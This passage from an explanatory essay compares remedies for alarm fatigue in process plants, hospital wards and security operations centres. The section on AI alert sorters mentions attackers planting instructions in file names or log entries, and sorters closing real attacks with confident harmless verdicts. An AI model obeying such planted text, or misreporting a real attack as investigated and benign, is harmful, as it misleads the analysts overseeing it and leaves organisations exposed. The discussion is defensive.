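A limit on the number of alarms also tempts managers to delete whichever ones are easiest to remove. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms*, a companion to EEMUA 191, tells companies to look at more than the count, including whether the most important alarms help operators understand what is happening.

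### Alarms that mean something

In the process industries, an alarm indicates a problem that requires the operator to do something, according to definitions that the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) takes from the two standards. If nobody can say what the operator should do, the message belongs in a log. Applying this rule on a hospital ward would remove most of the heart-rate alarms in Philadelphia, which were nearly all correct but almost never needed a response.

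If a company strictly requires every alarm to name an action, it will delete the alarm designed to detect new kinds of events. An alert that a machine is behaving in a way it never has before can't name an action, because nobody knows yet what is wrong. The company could keep this alarm by accepting "find out why" as an action, as long as somebody has time to do it.

Ranking alarms by severity helps people choose which to handle first, provided the top rank stays small. EEMUA 191 suggests that about 5 per cent of alarms should have high priority and 15 per cent medium. In the company data Hills analysed, the high-priority share averaged five to six times that level. At that rate, an operator with 288 alarms a day would have at least 72 high-priority ones instead of 14. Engineers have a reason to give their own alarms high priority, since nobody blames them for the attention those alarms take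 from other alarms.

Better settings can make alarms more accurate. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* describes workshops for intensive care nurses, after which the share of alarms that were false fell from 79.5 to 48.9 per cent. False alarms fell by more than half, and true ones rose from about 141 to 262. Loosening alarm limits can't by itself increase true alarms, so the nurses may have set the monitors more sensibly, or the patients measured after the workshops may have been sicker.

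### Sixty checks for a thousand alerts

Suppose a security team receives 1,000 alerts a day, ten of them from real attacks, and can investigate 60. Assume that an investigation always gives the right answer, and that software scores each alert by how suspicious it looks. The scores of harmless alerts follow a bell curve, and those of real attacks follow the same curve moved up by two standard deviations. A real attack then scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless alert about 92% of the time.

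The team finds an average of 0.6 attacks a day if it picks 60 alerts at random, and 6.5 if it picks the 60 with the highest scores. It could also raise the score threshold so that only 60 alerts get through on an ordinary day. It would then see the same 60 alerts as with ranking and find the same 6.5 attacks.

The two methods differ on unusual days. If alerts and attacks double, the raised threshold lets about 120 alerts through, and an analyst who takes them as they arrive gets to half of them. With ranking, the analyst still sees the worst alerts first.

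| Method | Ordinary day: found | Ordinary day: missed | Double day: found | Double day: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 19.4 |
| Highest 60 scores | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| Raised threshold, in order of arrival | 6.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 13.5 |

Ranking also keeps the other 940 alerts where an investigator can find them later. With a raised threshold, they never exist.

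Suppose a new kind of attack sets off one alert a day, and the software always scores that alert near the bottom because the attack is unlike anything in its data. Analysts who rely on ranking or a raised threshold will never see these alerts. Random sampling is the worst method for known attacks, but it gives analysts a 98 per cent chance of reviewing at least one within 60 days.

The team might compromise by checking the top 50 alerts and ten others at random. It would then find about one fewer known attack every three days, or 19 fewer over the 60 days, but would have a 47 per cent chance of opening the alert from the new attack. On those figures, the compromise is worthwhile only if the new attack would do at least about 40 times as much damage as an ordinary one. The random checks are also the team's only way of estimating how many attacks remain among the alerts it doesn't open.

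### AI that sorts alerts

AI systems can now do much of what an analyst does with an alert. They look up who owns the machine, read the logs around the event, write a verdict and, if the company allows it, close the alert. This is attractive because checking every alert by hand can take so many people. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to give each one ten minutes.

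A paper from SANS, which trains security staff, reports that organizations using AI-powered tools contain breaches about 108 days faster. A company that sells AI for investigating alerts sponsored the paper, and such companies are behind most of the recent figures. Companies that can afford the newest tools can also afford more analysts, so the tools may account for only part of the difference.

Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports on a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 security professionals. It found that 95 per cent of teams used AI to some extent, but that AI handled only 17 per cent of the workload on average. Daily alerts fell by 22 per cent between 2024 and 2025, to 2,992, but 63 per cent still went unaddressed. Vectra had recently launched its own AI analyst, so it stood to gain from showing that existing tools fell short. The figures also describe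 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

Independent evidence comes from neighbouring fields. Chromik (2022) reviewed hospital software for managing alarms and found strong evidence that it can ease alarm fatigue, though most of the publications were about developing the software. Some hospitals use "monitor watchers" to sort heart alerts before nurses see them. In a study reported by Chen, the watchers stopped 87 per cent of alerts. The alarms they passed on for lethal heart rhythms were still probably all false, since none led to a call for the resuscitation team.

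Whether an alert is harmless often depends on information outside the alert, such as whether a colleague installed a security tool that morning. The automated checks on AI agents failed in the same way when they lacked information about whose files were off limits. An AI sorter with access to staff calendars, change records and the inventory of machines should do much better than one given only the alert.

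The new danger is that the sorter will close alerts about real attacks. If it performs as well as the score in the example and closes 940 alerts a day, three or four of them will be real attacks, or about 1,300 a year. A ranked queue would leave those alerts visibly unopened, but the sorter marks them as investigated and explains why they are harmless, which could mislead an analyst who sees a related alert later. An attacker can also plant instructions in a file name or log entry in the hope that the sorter will follow them.

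It is uncertain how carefully analysts will check the verdicts. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a software company's summary of a survey of security teams, reports that 79 per cent use AI tools but only 36 per cent have built them into a defined workflow. Without such a workflow, analysts presumably decide for themselves when to believe the tool. Those who accept nearly every verdict are in the same position as people who routinely accept approval prompts.

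A company that uses a sorter therefore needs people to reopen some of the alerts it closes. Reopening them at random is slow, because only about one closed alert in 270 is real. Planting attacks and counting how many the sorter closes is much quicker.

### Planted threats

Airports have for years tested screeners with threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Whether the screener flags the picture or misses it, she then learns from the machine that it was a test.

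Adding fake weapons to baggage scans shows screeners threats often enough that they keep expecting them. It also gives them feedback they almost never get from real work, where threats are rare. If one bag in 100,000 holds a weapon and the machine adds a fake to one in 50, a screener sees 2,000 fakes for each real weapon. She might then be tempted to treat every weapon as a fake. The machine prevents this by revealing the test only after she has decided.

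In the laboratory, bursts of practice cases improved detection of rare targets but also made people raise more false alarms. At an airport, that would mean more searched bags and longer queues. A library of practice pictures also contains only threats that somebody has thought of, so it may make screeners quicker to recognize those threats but no better at spotting others.

Security teams can plant harmless copies of attacks in their own queue to measure how many their analysts catch. Twenty a month, at ten minutes each, would take a little over three hours. If analysts catch 18 of the 20, their true detection rate could be anywhere between about 68 and 99 per cent, so one month of tests is too little to judge by, but a year of tests would show a decline if there were one. The method also works on software. Anthropic's test of approval prompts similarly put a dangerous command among routine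 ones.

Tests can cause the alarm fatigue they measure, because staff who learn that half of their serious alerts are drills have a good reason to delay looking at the next one. CISA's red team avoided this by staging a real intrusion without telling the analysts. Such exercises are expensive, but they are the only planted tests in which the attacker can invent something new.

### Rest, spare time and a separate group

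Rest and rotation help when attention is failing, but not when a wide-awake analyst has learned that the alerts are worthless. Mackworth's volunteers recovered after a half-hour break, and such breaks take only staff time. Rotation also loses knowledge, because the person who takes over doesn't know, for example, that a particular customer's network always goes quiet on Fridays.

Spare time matters more than it seems to, because queues grow much faster than workload. For one analyst, with alerts that arrive at random and checks that vary in length, a standard result gives the average wait before she opens an alert:

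> wait = length of an average check × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

If an analyst takes ten minutes on average to check an alert and is busy 80 per cent of the time, an alert waits 40 minutes. If she is busy 95 per cent of the time, it waits more than three hours. The SANS paper cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that intruders take an average of 48 minutes to spread from the first machine they enter, so a team that looks only slightly busier than another may respond far too late. The drawback of spare time is that it looks like waste, and a manager under pressure will fill it with other work.

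A hospital can gain some of this capacity by pooling monitoring staff. Cleveland Clinic has a central unit that watches patients' heart monitors remotely and can call an emergency team directly. Its staff can keep watching while the ward nurse is busy, but they can't see when an alarm is caused by something harmless, such as a patient brushing his teeth.

None of these remedies detects an event that sets off no alarm. For that, an organization needs people who work outside the daily queue and look for what it would never show. Security teams call this threat hunting. If the team that does 60 checks a day has five analysts and moves one to threat hunting, it loses 12 checks a day, and she will have few findings at first. Managers who count closed alerts will be tempted to move her back in the first busy month. She should still work the queue sometimes, so that she keeps her sense of what is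 normal on the network. The case for such a group comes from how inattentional blindness works and from the habits of high-reliability organizations. No trial has measured how many new kinds of event such a group finds.

### Rules for starting and ending an emergency

Crisis normalization sets in when nobody has decided what would end the crisis. In the definitions that IChemE reproduces, an alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. Because the two limits differ, a plant that hovers around ten alarms doesn't go in and out of emergency all day. A security team could set its limits the same way. It might declare an emergency when urgent alerts wait more than an hour for attention, bring in outside help and postpone other work, and return to normal once the wait has stayed under 20 minutes for two days.

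An expiry date protects against a state of emergency that continues because nobody dares to end it. The United States added expiry dates to its terror alerts after years at the yellow level. But a declaration can lapse during a real emergency because the person who should renew it is on holiday, or renewal can become a formality. Requiring a new reason for each renewal, signed by somebody outside the team, makes both less likely.

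Stated criteria can also miss new kinds of emergency, since people write them with the last one in mind. A rule that nobody may close an investigated alert as false merely because they can't explain it would help. Staff at the government body in the CISA test closed a real alert about a system they could not identify. The rule has to be limited to alerts that somebody has examined, because at Illinois almost a quarter of all alerts, roughly 6,000 a day, had no known cause, and no manager could read them all.

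Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the work without having to persuade anyone first. At Milford Haven, staff kept the unit running when they should have shut it down, and the Thiokol engineers could only recommend a delay. If a shutdown costs $200,000 and an explosion $50 million, stopping is right whenever the chance of an explosion is above 0.4 per cent, so most correct shutdowns will look unnecessary afterwards. A person who is blamed for them will soon stop using her authority. She can also be wrong, asleep or under pressure from above, so she needs a deputy and a manager who isn't responsible for the production target.

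### Which remedies help with a novel event?

| Remedy | Cause it treats | What it costs | Effect on a novel event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser limits or a higher threshold | Distrust, overload | More missed dangers | **Nothing**, and may hide it |
| Short delays | Distrust, overload | Real alarms arrive later | **Nothing** |
| Merging duplicates | Overload, habituation | Lost detail | **Nothing** |
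| Alarm-rate limits | Overload | Managers may delete useful alarms | **Nothing**, unless staff use the time saved to search |
| Ranking by severity | Overload | Everything drifts to the top rank | **Nothing**, and may put it last |
| An action for every alarm | Distrust | Loss of alarms that only say "unusual" | **Nothing**, unless "find out why" counts as an action |
| Planted copies of known threats | Failing attention | More false alarms | **Nothing** |
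| Red-team exercises | None directly, but they reveal failures | Expensive and infrequent | Some practice, if the attackers invent something |
| Rest and rotation | Failing attention | Staff time and lost local knowledge | A little, since rested people notice more |
| Spare capacity | Overload | Idle time that managers want to fill | Time to look into something odd |
| A separate group that searches | None of the four | Fewer alerts checked, few early results | The most direct help, but nobody has measured it |
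| AI that sorts alerts | Overload, distrust | Wrongly closed alerts that nobody sees | **Nothing** if it closes what it doesn't recognize |
| Random checks of closed alerts | None directly, but they reveal misses | Fewer known attacks found | A modest chance, if the event sets off any alert |
| Emergency rules with an end date | Crisis normalization | An emergency may lapse too early | Some, if the rules cover what nobody can explain |
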